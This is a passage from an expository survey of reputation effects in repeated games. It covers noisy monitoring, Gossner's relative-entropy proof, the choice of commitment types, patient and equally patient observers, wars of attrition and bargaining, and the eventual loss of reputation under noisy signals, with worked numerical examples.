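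With noise, a reputation can fall even when the player keeps to the commitment, so the simple count of doubtful periods no longer works. Observers may also hold a mistaken belief that their evidence never contradicts. To allow for this, the 1992 theorem uses a wider set of replies. A reply is *ε-confirmed* for a commitment if it is optimal against some behavior that, given that reply, would produce each signal with a probability less than ε away from the commitment's. The definition also excludes replies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. For very small ε, a patient player can secure almost what the commitment earns against the ε-confirmed reply that is worst for the player. The proof shows that, with high probability, observers make badly wrong forecasts in only a limited number of periods.

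If the signals distinguish every way of playing from every other, this wider set contains only the ordinary best replies. Then, except in games with exceptional payoffs, the lowest and highest equilibrium payoffs both approach the commitment payoff, calculated with random commitments allowed.

Noise can increase what a firm gains from a reputation. Suppose the firm is a restaurant, where a good meal follows high effort two times in three and low effort one time in three. If customers know that the restaurant is normal, Mailath's formula gives a best equilibrium payoff of 2 − (1 − 2/3)/(2/3 − 1/3) = 1, which is no more than it would earn from permanent low effort. Punishing every bad meal would hurt a hard-working restaurant too often. If customers think there is a small chance that the restaurant is a commitment type, a patient restaurant again earns close to 2. This is its average payoff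 from the start of the game, and the reputation may eventually wear away.

### Gossner's proof

The 1992 proof is technically demanding. *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation* (Gossner, 2011) gives a shorter one using relative entropy, a measure of how bad a forecast is on average. If outcomes x occur with probabilities p(x) and an observer expects them with probabilities f(x), the relative entropy is the sum of p(x) log(p(x)/f(x)) over all outcomes. It is zero only if the forecast is exactly right.

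Mailath and Samuelson set out the proof in three steps. First, observers give weight μ to the commitment type, so the probability f they assign to any record is at least μ times p, the record's probability if the player behaves like that type. The ratio p/f is therefore at most 1/μ, and the total error in forecasting the record is at most −log μ. Second, this total is the sum of the expected errors in each period, so the limit holds however many periods there are. Third, observers give a wrong reply only when their error in that period is large enough, so the expected number of periods with wrong replies is at most −log μ divided by the smallest such error.

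With μ = 0.01, the total error is at most 4.6 (using natural logarithms). When customers see effort directly, they buy the cheap product from a hard-working firm only if their error in that period is at least log 2, or 0.69, so this can happen in at most 6 periods, as before. With the restaurant's noisy meals, the minimum error falls to about 0.057, because even a customer who expects high effort only half the time forecasts the meals fairly well. The limit therefore rises to about 81 periods.

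For this game, Gossner's method gives a guaranteed payoff of 2 × (1 − (1 − δ)(−log μ)/e), where e is the smallest error that leads to a wrong reply. At δ = 0.99 and μ = 0.01, the firm is guaranteed 1.87 if customers see its effort. If they see only meals, which are a noisy signal of effort, the guarantee is 0.37, less than the firm could get by never working hard. At δ = 0.999, the guarantee with noisy signals rises to 1.84. A player with a noisy record therefore needs to be much more patient to rely on its reputation.

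### Observers who see too little

The guarantee can fail if players who doubt the reputation can avoid interacting with the patient player. In Mailath and Samuelson's purchase game, a customer decides whether to buy before the firm chooses its effort, and both get 0 if she doesn't buy. Customers who expect low effort don't buy, so they never see whether the firm would have chosen high effort. Not buying is then a confirmed reply to high effort in the sense of the 1992 theorem, and there is an equilibrium in which even a patient firm earns nothing. The chain store game avoids this problem because a competitor who doubts that the store will fight enters and sees it fight.

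Observers may also see what a player does without seeing the circumstances. A country that wants to deter attacks needs a reputation for fighting when attacked and holding back otherwise. Outsiders see how often it fights, but they may not know whether it had detected an attack each time. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky 2024) shows that the 1992 guarantee can then be nearly vacuous, because a country that fights half the time might be responding to attacks or fighting at random, and only the first policy deters anyone.

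They restore the guarantee by looking at the country's own incentives. In their example, the country correctly detects whether its opponent has attacked with probability p. After detecting no attack, it gets 1 if it holds back and x if it fights. After detecting an attack, it gets y if it holds back and 0 if it fights. Both x and y are between 0 and 1, so fighting lowers its payoff by y after a detected attack and by 1 − x otherwise.

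If x + y is below 1, fighting lowers the country's payoff less when it has detected an attack, so a normal country that fights a given share of the time prefers to do so when it detects attacks. Outsiders who know this can work out the policy from the frequency of fighting alone. Luo and Wolitzky call such a policy *confound-defeating*, meaning that the player strictly prefers it to any other policy that produces the same frequency of actions. A patient country then earns at least p, its commitment payoff. If x + y is above 1, fighting lowers the payoff less when the country has detected no attack, and for a small prior its payoff can fall to nearly 1 − p + py.

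With p = 0.9 and y = 0.3, a patient country is guaranteed a payoff of about 0.9 if x is 0.5, but it may get only about 0.37 if x is 0.8. The result also requires observers to believe that a committed country is much more likely to be the type that responds to attacks than the type that fights just as often but at random.

### Observers who care about the type itself

The theorem assumes that observers care about the player's type only because it affects what the player does. *Reputation Effects under Interdependent Values* (Pei, 2018) studies cases where the type matters to them directly. For example, an incumbent may know more about demand than its competitors do. In the paper's example, demand is either high or low, which could refer to how strongly buyers respond to prices. A competitor that enters and is fought loses 1 in the high state but gains 1 in the low state, so the threat of a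 fight deters entry only if competitors believe that the state is high.

Repeated fighting still convinces competitors that the incumbent will fight, but it may also convince them that the state is low, in which case they enter anyway. Pei shows that the usual guarantee holds for all incumbent payoffs only if normal incumbents in the low state are sufficiently rare compared with committed ones, so a tiny μ is no longer enough.

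The guarantee holds again if fighting reduces the incumbent's payoff more in the low state, because fights then tend to be evidence that the state is high. Pei proves this for a general class of games in which the observer has two choices. In the example, if the high state is more than 50% likely, a patient incumbent in that state earns at least about its commitment payoff of 2 in every equilibrium, even when committed incumbents are extremely rare.

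If the high state is less likely than that and commitment types are rare, Pei also predicts how the incumbent behaves. In the high state it fights in every period. In the low state it chooses at random, once and for all, between always fighting and always accommodating. A single lapse makes competitors think the low state is more likely, so the incumbent can't shirk now and then as it can in Li and Pei's model.

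### Games that may end early

A patient player can accept a few bad periods at the start only if it survives them. If each fight had an even chance of putting the chain store out of business, the store would have a 1 in 64 chance of surviving six fights. Luo (2025), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, studies games in which the players' actions affect the chance that the game ends for good. He shows that the normal type's equilibrium payoff can then be close to zero, even when its commitment payoff is very high and it weighs every future period as much as the present one.

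Luo finds two conditions that together restore the commitment payoff. The player must have enough to gain from the commitment action, including through each action's effect on its chance of survival. Observers must also behave the same way whenever they hold the same beliefs about the player's type, which economists call a Markov restriction. In his version of the chain-store game, the first condition holds if an incumbent that accommodates is sufficiently unlikely to survive. If the Markov restriction also holds, the incumbent always fights and nobody enters.

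Without the Markov restriction, the same low chance of survival also allows equilibria in which the incumbent earns almost nothing. In these equilibria, later competitors reward it for having accommodated, although it will probably be out of business before it can collect. Luo considers such equilibria potentially pathological. But the restriction is strong. If everyone knows that the incumbent is normal, their beliefs never change, so the restriction prevents competitors from responding to its record and makes deterrence impossible.

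## Which commitment types to assume

A player can build a reputation only for conduct that observers already think possible, and the analyst decides what the observers in a model think possible. Kreps and Wilson assumed that the incumbent might be a fighter and found deterrence, while Kreps and colleagues assumed that Row might play tit-for-tat and found cooperation. A sceptic can object that the analyst's choice of type determines the result. Fudenberg and Maskin formalised this objection as a theorem in the same paper as their folk theorem for discounted games.

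### A type for almost every outcome

The theorem concerns long-run players who repeat a game a known number of times. The target can be any feasible outcome that gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the single round (a static equilibrium). Each player is normal except with a small probability μ of being a type that follows a trigger strategy. This type plays its part in the target as long as everybody else does, and after any departure it plays that static equilibrium for the rest of the game. However small μ is, a long enough game has a sequential equilibrium in which average payoffs are close to those of the target.

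Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, use a prisoners' dilemma with convenient numbers:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| Row defects | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the static equilibrium both players defect and earn 1. Let the target be mutual cooperation, and suppose that n rounds remain and nobody has defected yet. If a normal Row defects now, it earns at most 6 in this round and 1 in each later one, or n + 5 in total. If it cooperates until Column defects, it earns 5n against a trigger type. Against a normal Column, the worst that can happen is that Column defects immediately, which leaves Row with 0 now and 1 in each later round, or n − 1. Cooperating is therefore better if

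5μn + (1 − μ)(n − 1) > n + 5, or n > (6 − μ)/(4μ).

With μ = 0.1 and 20 rounds left, Row gets at most 25 by defecting and at least 27.1 by cooperating. With 10 rounds left, the figures are 15 and 13.1, so the argument no longer rules out defection. It rules out defection only when 15 or more rounds are left. During those rounds both types cooperate, so the probability of a trigger type stays at μ. In a game of 1,000 rounds with μ = 0.1, the players therefore cooperate in at least the first 986. With μ = 0.01, the threshold rises to 150 rounds left.

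The outcome changes if μ stays at 0.1 but the type follows a pattern in which both players cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds Row defects and Column cooperates. Row then averages 5.5 and Column 2.5. Column's average is still more than 1, and by the same comparison the pattern continues until fewer than 40 rounds remain. A type that cooperates in only one round in ten would produce a third outcome, in which each player averages 1.4. Knowing the payoffs, the length of the game and μ is therefore not enough to predict which of these outcomes would occur.

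For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin prove a stronger version that also covers targets worse than the static equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could secure alone. This takes harsher punishments, which normal players would not carry out near a known end. The proof therefore uses a more elaborate commitment type, which watches for misconduct during a transitional stretch late in the game and punishes it in the final stretch. The proof also requires observers to believe that anyone who misbehaves in the transitional stretch is certainly a commitment type. Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge that the result fails if observers conclude that the player is normal. They offer a variant in which the commitment type sometimes errs during that stretch, so that the required belief follows from Bayes' rule.

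They don't conclude that reputation models are useless, because an analyst can still argue for or against an equilibrium by asking whether the type behind it is plausible. Wolitzky adds that a set of types tailored to one target is special, and that predictions may be much sharper when observers consider a wide range of types.

### What short-run observers change

The theorem's wide range of outcomes depends on all players caring about the future. When a patient player faces short-run observers, Levine and Fudenberg's payoff bound holds as long as the observers believe the player could be the best commitment type, whatever else they suspect. Mailath and Samuelson note that more intricate types would not raise the bound, so the analyst doesn't need to search for them.

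This is a good answer to the objection, but the modeler still has to choose which types to assume. In the product-choice game, the firm's guaranteed payoff is higher if customers think it might be committed to working hard 51% of the time than if the only helpful type they consider always works hard. If they consider neither type, the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the firm's payoff.

### Types derived from payoffs

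A commitment type looks less arbitrary if it follows from payoffs that somebody might have. An owner who enjoys price wars, for example, would fight every entrant. Mailath and Samuelson construct such a type formally by giving it a payoff of 1 whenever it takes its action and 0 otherwise, whatever the other players do. Payoffs that make the action best in a single round aren't enough, because a player who cares about the future may choose a different action to influence later play. Kreps and Wilson's strong incumbent does this when entrants would interpret a fight as a sign of weakness.

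Unusual payoffs that stay the same from round to round don't explain every commitment type. Weinstein and Yildiz point out that in the prisoners' dilemma, such payoffs produce only players who always cooperate or always defect, and neither affects what normal players do. Tit-for-tat needs a more complicated explanation. They show that for any plan a commitment type might follow in a finitely repeated game, there is a payoff-maximising "twin" for whom that plan is the only reasonable one. The twin is unsure of its own payoffs and believes that its choices matter only against certain rare opponents, so it plans for them even though it will probably never meet one. These opponents can be so rare that normal players face almost the same situation as before.

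The result shows that commitment types need not be irrational. But since some rational type follows each plan, the result gives no reason to prefer one plan to another, and it relies on players who don't know their own payoffs. Weinstein and Yildiz consider this an important limitation.

They also prove an opposite result, which is more useful for choosing types. If everybody knows that the payoffs are very close to the normal ones, and repeatedly eliminating inferior actions solves the single round, as it does in the prisoners' dilemma, then the players repeat that solution however long the game is. For example, no reputation can form if the only doubt is whether Row values mutual cooperation at 5 or at 5.01. The alternative payoffs can have a very small probability, but they have to differ substantially from the normal ones.

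### Types that keep their word

Firms and governments often announce what they intend to do. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) replaces the type committed to one action with an honest type, which chooses its own promises and keeps them whenever it can. The analyst then doesn't have to guess which action the player is committed to.

In one model, a firm privately learns its costs in each period and receives a signal about which actions will be feasible. It promises an action, and then the firm and a new customer make their choices. The customer knows the current promise and whether the firm kept each earlier one, but not what those promises were or whether the firm had an excuse for breaking them. An opportunistic firm can promise anything and then take any feasible action.

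A reputation for honesty can be worth more than a reputation for a fixed action because circumstances change. In the paper's example, a firm that sells high quality earns 1 when its costs are low and −1 when they are high, and the two cases are equally likely. Customers buy only if they expect high quality. Leaving aside periods with only one feasible action, a firm known for always supplying high quality averages 0, while a firm known for honesty averages 0.5 because it can limit its promises of high quality to periods when costs are low.

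Under two conditions, a patient firm of either type earns nearly its commitment payoff in every equilibrium. The first is that any action may occasionally be the only feasible one. An honest firm then sometimes has to announce each action, so customers can't treat a promise alone as proof of dishonesty. Without this condition, Fudenberg and colleagues find equilibria in which both types earn 0. The second condition is that when the firm makes a promise, it almost always knows what it will be able to do. If customers still distrust a promise, they must think an opportunistic firm would probably break it, so the firm improves its reputation by keeping it.

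Unforeseen events weaken this argument. In 1992 Lincoln Electric promised to share its domestic profits with its workers, but losses at foreign businesses it had recently bought wiped out the surplus. Someone who sees only a record of kept and broken promises can't tell such a case from a betrayal.

Suppose events beyond a firm's control make it break 2% of its promises of high quality but only 1% of its promises of low quality. If customers expect an honest firm to promise low quality, a firm that promises high quality will break its word twice as often as they expect, even if it never cheats. Suppose customers also expect an opportunistic firm to behave well and break about 2% of its promises. The firm's reputation then slowly declines, with the logarithm of the odds that it is honest falling by about 0.004 per period on average. Once customers become suspicious enough to expect an opportunistic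 firm to break half its promises, the same conduct raises that logarithm by about 0.59 per period, which makes up for about 150 periods of decline.

In this model the number of suspicious periods has no fixed limit, unlike in Levine and Fudenberg's. Fudenberg and colleagues can limit only the share of such periods, which approaches zero as unforeseen failures become rarer. Their guarantee is therefore weak for a player who often makes promises it may be unable to keep.

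More information doesn't necessarily help. If customers see every past promise and action, there can be an equilibrium in which an opportunistic firm earns 1.75, although its commitment payoff is close to 2. An honest firm may make different promises because its interests differ. An opportunistic firm must then imitate those promises as well as keep its own, which may reduce its payoff too much. The guarantee also fails when customers can't tell whether the promised action is good for them. In an example where the better action depends on facts that only the firm knows, nobody buys and the firm earns 0 instead of 2, even though it keeps its word whenever it can.

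### When every type is tempted

Assuming an honest type still means assuming that some type cannot betray anyone. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei 2020) removes that assumption too. A buyer first decides whether to trust a seller, and both get 0 if he doesn't. If he does, the seller earns 1 from low effort and 1 − θ from high effort, where θ is her cost of high effort. Buyers don't know θ, but they know it is above zero, so every type of seller would gain in the current round by betraying them with low effort. They trust her only if they think the probability of high effort is at least γ.

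A seller who could bind herself would make a high effort with probability γ and earn 1 − γθ. Pei shows that the most a patient seller can earn in equilibrium is approximately

(1 − γθ) × (1 − θ₁)/(1 − γθ₁),

where θ₁ is the lowest cost that buyers think possible. For a patient seller, it doesn't matter how likely they think that cost is.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the seller's own cost is 0.6. If buyers knew her cost, she could earn at most 0.4. If they think it might be as low as 0.5, she can earn up to 0.47. The maximum rises to 0.62 if the lowest possible cost is 0.2, and to 0.68 if it is 0.05, which is close to her commitment payoff of 0.7. A reputation can therefore be valuable even if every possible type is tempted, as long as one of them is tempted only slightly. The type with the lowest cost gains nothing from reputation, because there is no lower-cost type for her to imitate.

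Two constraints produce the formula. First, the lowest-cost seller must not be able to earn more than 1 − θ₁ by copying a higher-cost seller, which limits how profitable the higher-cost seller's behavior can be. Second, buyers learn to predict what they will get, so over time they must receive high effort in at least a share γ of their purchases. When the lowest cost is 0.2, the best outcome for the seller whose cost is 0.6 has high effort in 44% of periods, low effort in 44%, and no purchase in the remaining 11%.

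Pei also questions commitment types that act at random, such as a seller who works hard 51% of the time whatever happens. In the equilibria that are best for the seller, this behavior is optimal only for someone who is indifferent between all outcomes of a round, meaning that she neither minds effort nor gains from a sale.

The formula gives only the seller's highest equilibrium payoff, though. It doesn't rule out equilibria in which buyers never trust her and she earns 0. Models with commitment types have the same weakness when buyers can refuse to buy before seeing any effort. When both sides move at once, commitment types, unlike Pei's types, can guarantee the seller a good payoff.

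### Drawing up and testing a list of types

For a real threat or promise, the list of types should start with one that always takes the commitment action, since the payoff bound with short-run observers depends on it. Next come versions of the normal player who are less tempted to give way, and the analyst should ask how weak a temptation observers would find believable. If the player makes public promises, the list also needs a type that keeps its word, with an estimate of how often events would prevent this. Finally, the list should include the unhelpful types that any observer would think of, such as a player who never keeps a commitment or who keeps it only until a certain date.

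The analyst can then check whether the conclusion still holds when other types are added. In the prisoners' dilemma above, with trigger types at 10%, adding players who always defect changes nothing, because the comparison already allows for immediate defection. Adding players who always cooperate weakens the conclusion, because a defector can exploit them until the end. If they make up 10% of players, the guarantee of cooperation requires at least 18 remaining rounds instead of 15. At 30% it requires 42, and at 40% it disappears for a game of any length. In general, the guarantee fails once unconditional cooperators are four times as common as trigger types, so if trigger types are only 1% of players, 4% unconditional cooperators are enough. Cooperation might still occur, but this argument would no longer establish it.

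Another check is to replace the main type with an equally plausible one that has the same prior. If the prediction changes as much as it did between mutual cooperation and the alternating pattern, it came from the choice of type. A contrived type often has the predicted outcome written into its plan. Few people would think of a Row that expects to exploit Column in every even round unless they already had that outcome in mind. A result is also suspect if it needs one particular belief after a move that should never happen, or if the only payoffs that explain the type's conduct are rewards for following the plan itself. An incumbent that likes to fight passes these checks more easily, because one can describe it without knowing how many towns there are or what the entrants will do. Where possible, the list of types should also reflect evidence about what observers believe, such as the priors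 that subjects bring to laboratory games.

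## When the other side is patient too

The payoff bound for a patient player assumes that observers are short-run. An observer who plans ahead also has to consider how the player would react to her reply, and she may learn nothing about that from a long record of one action.

### How fear of punishment defeats a reputation

Mailath and Samuelson adapt an example from a 1993 paper by Klaus Schmidt. Row wants to build a reputation and Column observes him. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

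| | Column plays L | Column plays C | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays T | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −7, 9 |
| Row plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row would like to be known for always playing T, because Column's best reply is L, which would earn Row 10. Column thinks there is an 80% chance that Row is normal, a 10% chance that he always plays T, and a 10% chance that he is an "enforcer". The enforcer plays T as long as Column alternates between L and R. If she breaks the pattern, he plays B for the rest of the game.

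In one equilibrium, Column keeps to the pattern and every type of Row plays T in every round. Column averages 9.5 and Row 1.5. If Column played L out of turn, she would earn 10 a round against the first two types but at most 1 against the enforcer, for an average of at most 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1. She therefore keeps playing R every other round, although she is certain that Row is about to play T. She doesn't have to be very patient, since a discount factor of about 0.65 is enough. Row can't do better by playing B, because Column would then play C forever and he would earn 1.

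Playing T for longer doesn't help Row, because the enforcer would have done the same. As Wolitzky explains, Row can convince Column that he will play T, but not that he would go on playing it if she started to reply well. Atakan and Ekmekci (2009), in *Reputation with Long Run Players and Imperfect Observation*, point out that the punishment Column fears can come from the normal type, once he has shown that he isn't committed, as well as from another commitment type.

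### What restores the guarantee against a less patient observer

Economists have found several conditions under which Row can again count on a good payoff. In the results in this part, Column's discount factor is fixed and Row's approaches 1, so Row is much more patient than Column.

Schmidt's condition is that the commitment action holds Column to her minmax payoff, the most she can secure when Row tries to minimize her payoff. If she plays anything other than a best reply to it, she gets less than that while Row keeps playing it. No equilibrium can give her less than her minmax payoff on average, so she will do this only if she thinks there is a real chance that Row will soon stop. Each time he doesn't, his reputation jumps, and this can happen only a limited number of times, as with short-run observers.

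The chain store's threat to fight meets this condition, because a competitor that stays out earns 0 and the incumbent can't push it any lower. The promise of high effort in the product-choice game does not, because a customer who trusts the firm earns 3 and could be pushed down to 1. Threats therefore work against patient observers more reliably than promises do. But meeting the condition doesn't always help. In the prisoners' dilemma, defection holds the other player to the minimum, but a reputation for defecting earns Row no more than he could get without one.

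When the condition fails, Row may still have a weaker guarantee. Thomas, Cripps and Schmidt, in *Reputation in perturbed repeated games*, derive one that holds whatever other types Column considers possible. In the battle of the sexes, for example, both players want to coordinate, but Row earns 3 and Column 1 if they meet on Row's preferred action, and the payoffs are reversed on Column's. They earn nothing if they fail to coordinate. Column can secure 3/4 whatever Row does. If Row always plays his preferred action, Column must eventually match it at least three quarters of the time, or she would earn less than 3/4. Row is therefore guaranteed about 3 × 3/4 = 2.25, compared with a commitment payoff of 3.

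Noise can also restore the guarantee, as Masaki Aoyagi and a group led by Marco Celentani showed separately in 1996. Suppose Row sometimes misreads Column's moves in Schmidt's example. An enforcer would then sometimes punish her by mistake. If Row keeps playing T through many apparent breaks in the pattern, Column can conclude that he isn't an enforcer and start playing L every time. Without noise, she would have to break the pattern herself to find out. More generally, when every sequence of signals can occur, Column learns Row's whole strategy, including how he responds to good and bad replies. Row can then build a reputation for a strategy that rewards and punishes her, which may earn him more than committing to any single action.

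The last condition, from a 1997 paper by Robert Evans and Jonathan Thomas, is that Column thinks Row might be a type that punishes her for replying badly. Row can imitate this type by carrying out the punishments. Wolitzky notes that Column should then eventually reply well. The enforcer in Schmidt's example instead punishes Column for replying well too often.

### Two equally patient players

If both players are equally patient, a reputation can fail even when they want the same thing. Suppose each earns 1 if Row plays T and Column plays L, and both earn 0 otherwise. Row may be committed to T, and Column to L. Thomas and Cripps (1997), in *Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games*, proved that a player with such a reputation can be held close to the minmax payoff, here 0, if players are patient enough and commitment is rare enough. This can happen even though it seems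 that either player could bring about the outcome they both want just by persisting. Wolitzky states the result for the case where both players may be committed.

*Lecture 5* (Pei 2023) describes the equilibrium for the simpler case in which only Row may be committed. It begins with a waiting phase of N rounds in which Column plays R, so both players earn nothing. A normal Row usually plays T but occasionally plays B. If he plays T throughout the phase, they play T and L forever afterward. If he plays B during the phase while Column plays R, they move to an equilibrium that is worth the same to him as continuing to wait. But if he plays B in a round when Column plays L instead, both earn 0 from then on.

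With a discount factor of 0.99 and a prior of 1%, the waiting phase can last 171 rounds. In the first round, Column expects B with a probability of about 5%. Trying L would probably earn her 1 immediately, but one round counts for 1% of her total, and she has a 5% chance of losing everything that comes later. The expected gain and loss are equal, so she is willing to play R. Because B is so unlikely, she learns little from seeing T, and Row's reputation rises by at most 6% of its current level in each round.

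| Prior μ | Discount factor | Possible length of waiting phase | Average payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 171 rounds | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 1,722 rounds | 0.18 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 231 rounds | 0.10 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 268 rounds | 0.07 |

More patience doesn't help Row here, because the waiting phase grows in proportion. A smaller risk is enough to deter a more patient Column, so she learns more slowly. The payoff in this construction is roughly 1/(1 + ln(1/μ)), which falls towards zero very slowly as commitment becomes rarer.

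This equilibrium is fragile. Pei notes that it fails if Row might be a commitment type that plays every action with some probability, or if the players can renegotiate. The second objection seems strong in practice, since the punishment leaves both players with nothing when they could agree to coordinate.

The order of moves matters too. *Reputation with Long Run Players* (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2008) studies games in which one player sees the other's move before responding. If Column moves first and plays L, Row can play T to earn 1 at once and improve his reputation. He would give up both by punishing her, so his threat to do so is no longer believable. A patient Row who may be committed then earns nearly 1 in every equilibrium that excludes empty threats, if other commitment types are rare. When the players move simultaneously, Row chooses B before he knows that Column has played L, so he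 never has to decide in that round whether to punish her at his own expense.

Noise also helps Row when both players are equally patient. In *Reputation in Repeated Moral Hazard Games* (2014), the same two economists assume that Column sees Row's actions exactly, while Row sees only a noisy signal of hers. If Column earns more than her minmax payoff when Row gets his best outcome, and she thinks he might be a suitable commitment type, a patient Row can secure that outcome. The result doesn't hold if Column might also be a commitment type.

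With perfect monitoring and simultaneous moves, few games guarantee Row his best outcome. In 2005, Martin Cripps, Eddie Dekel and Wolfgang Pesendorfer identified one group that does, games with strictly conflicting interests, in which the commitment action gives Row his best outcome and holds Column to her minimum. Pei explains that Column then has nothing further to lose. She will fail to play her best reply only if Row is fairly likely to abandon the commitment action, and in that case his reputation rises quickly when he sticks to it.

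### When both sides have a reputation to protect

Two players with opposing interests may each try to outlast the other. Kreps and Wilson analyse this in their second model, where a single competitor can enter the chain store's market repeatedly. The chain store may be strong, as before, but the competitor may be strong too, meaning it profits from entering even when the chain store fights. A weak player on either side can pretend to be strong. Once one of them gives in, the other gets its preferred outcome for almost all the remaining time.

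This is a war of attrition, in which both sides lose by fighting and each hopes the other will quit first. A weak incumbent loses 1 per unit of time during the fight, and a weak entrant loses 1 − *b*. If *t* units of time remain, the incumbent gains *at* when the entrant quits, and the entrant gains *bt* when the incumbent quits. Each weak player must be indifferent between quitting and holding on, so the entrant has to quit at a rate of 1/(*at*) and the incumbent at a rate of (1 − *b*)/(*bt*).

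In a market that lasts 100 months, with a = 2 and b = 1/2, the entrant initially quits at a rate of 0.5% a month and the incumbent at 1%. With 10 months left, the rates are 5% and 10%. As the fight goes on, each player becomes more convinced that the other is strong. With these payoffs, both become certain at the same moment only if the entrant's reputation equals the square root of the incumbent's.

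If the incumbent starts with a reputation of 4%, the entrant needs 20% to match it. An entrant with a reputation of only 10% gives up immediately with probability 1/2, and if it enters, its reputation doubles to 20%. Half the fights that begin last more than 37 months, and a fight between two strong players continues to the end, although both know after 96 months that neither will quit. A weak incumbent expects to earn 100 in total. It would expect about 200 if it knew the entrant was weak, so a 10% chance of facing a strong entrant halves the value of its reputation.

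Such a war can develop only if both sides have a long-term stake. If the incumbent instead faces a series of identical entrants that each play once, Kreps and Wilson find that a weak first entrant nearly always stays out, because it gains little from pretending to be strong.

### Bargaining against someone who may never concede

Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul applied the same idea to bargaining in 2000. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser use a simple version of that model in *Reputational Spillovers* (2026). Two parties must divide a surplus of 1, and each demands a share α greater than one half. A commitment type never gives up its demand. A rational party can concede at any time, keeping 1 − α and giving the other party α.

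Suppose both demand 60% and the interest rate r is 10% a year. Waiting a year to receive 0.4 costs about 0.04. A concession by the other side would add 0.2, so each party is willing to wait only if the other concedes at a rate of 20% a year. In general the rate is

λ = r(1 − α)/(2α − 1).

If both demand 75%, the rate is only 5% a year. Greedier demands therefore lead to longer disputes, because each side gives up more by conceding and loses less by waiting to receive the smaller share.

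Now suppose one party has a 10% reputation for never conceding and the other has a 5% reputation. The weaker party concedes immediately with probability 1 − 5/10 = 1/2. If it doesn't, its reputation rises to 10%, and both then concede at the same rate. With demands of 60%, any party that hasn't conceded after 11.5 years is certainly committed. The weaker party's expected payoff is 0.4 and the stronger party's is 0.5, while delay and permanent deadlock destroy the remaining 0.1. If both reputations were ten times smaller, the expected payoffs would be the same, but the dispute could last twice as long.

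A reputation for toughness thus helps a player in a single dispute if it is stronger than the opponent's. This advantage doesn't depend on a particular timetable of offers. Atakan and Ekmekci note that bargaining games with frequent offers approach the same war of attrition, and prove a similar result for repeated games such as the battle of the sexes.

### One reputation in several disputes

Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser study a player who has to maintain one reputation in two disputes at once. A firm, for example, may be negotiating with two unions that both see every concession. If the firm gives in to one union, it reveals that it isn't committed, so it has to give in to the other immediately.

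Let each dispute be over a surplus of 1, with demands of 60% as before. Solving their model for one set of reputations gives these expected payoffs:

| Party | Reputation for never conceding | Payoff if disputes are separate | Payoff if disputes are linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union A | 16% | 0.525 | 0.479 |
| Firm | 6% | 0.867 | 0.800 |
| Union B | 4% | 0.400 | 0.450 |

In separate disputes, the firm is weaker than union A but stronger than union B, which often concedes to it at once. When the disputes are linked, union A can wait while the other two fight. If the firm concedes now, it loses its chance of winning either dispute, so holding out delays two settlements instead of one. The firm is therefore willing to wait only if union B concedes at twice the usual rate. While union B holds out, its reputation then rises faster than the firm's. To make up the difference, the firm concedes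 to both unions at the start with probability 1/4, which benefits union B, the weakest party.

Linking the disputes changes payoffs only when one of the unions has a stronger reputation than the firm. In this example, the firm's loss stays the same if all three reputations shrink in proportion, so it doesn't depend on commitment being common. The firm may do worse if each union sees only that the other has reached an agreement, and not who conceded. Any agreement is then a sign that the firm may be flexible, so the firm can lose even when all three start with equal reputations.

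### Testing a real case

How much a reputation guarantees the player depends first on which side is more patient. If the observer will soon leave or cares little about later rounds, the bound for short-run observers is a reasonable guide. If the player is patient and the observer only moderately so, the guarantee depends on the conditions above. If both are equally patient, it also depends on who moves first and how clearly each side sees the other. If both have reputations to protect, the relative strength of those reputations matters more than the absolute strength of either.

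The observer's decision also depends on what she risks by responding well. Let g be what she would gain per round if the player kept to his record, and l what she would lose per round if he punished her, both compared with her present payoff. A patient observer will hold back if she thinks the chance of punishment is above g/(g + l). In Schmidt's example, g is 0.5 and l is 8.5, so she will hold back if she thinks the chance is above 1 in 18. When l is zero, as it is for a competitor that already stays out of the market, she loses nothing by responding well, however likely she thinks punishment is. For a promise, l is often large, and a long record does little to reduce her suspicion unless it includes occasions when someone responded well and the player then kept his word.

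## How long a reputation lasts when the record is noisy

The payoff bound for short-run observers concerns a patient player's average earnings from the start of the game, so a player can have high average earnings and still lose its reputation later. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that if observers see only noisy signals, a normal player eventually loses its reputation, however patient it is.

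### The theorem and its conditions

The setting is that of Levine and Fudenberg's 1992 theorem on noisy signals. The result has three conditions:

1. Every signal can follow every action. In Mailath's restaurant, a good meal follows high effort two times in three and low effort one time in three, so no single meal proves anything.
2. The signals reveal the action over time. Customers who saw enough meals could tell from the share of good ones how often the restaurant worked hard.
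3. Observers have only one best reply to the commitment action, and the two together are not a static equilibrium. Customers who expect high effort buy the expensive product, and the restaurant would then rather shirk.

Under these conditions, a normal player's reputation converges to zero with probability 1 in every Nash equilibrium.

The third condition excludes some threats from the theorem. A plan to fight costs the chain store nothing while competitors stay out, so fighting and staying out form a static equilibrium. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a reputation for fighting will fade. A restaurant's promise of high effort does meet the condition, because the restaurant has to pay for that effort every evening.

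The result depends on noise because a normal firm can keep working hard forever in equilibrium if customers see its effort. But the theorem also covers a player whose actions everyone sees if the commitment type acts randomly. For example, if the commitment type works hard with probability 3/4, customers who see low effort once can't conclude that the firm is normal.

### Why the normal type gives itself away

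Suppose a normal restaurant's reputation settled at some level above zero. It could stay there only if customers had come to expect the same meals from both types, since otherwise they would learn something from each meal. They must therefore expect the normal restaurant to work hard too, so they buy the expensive product and will keep buying it for a long time whatever the next meal is like. The restaurant can predict this. It gains by shirking and loses almost nothing later, so it shirks, which contradicts the customers' expectation.

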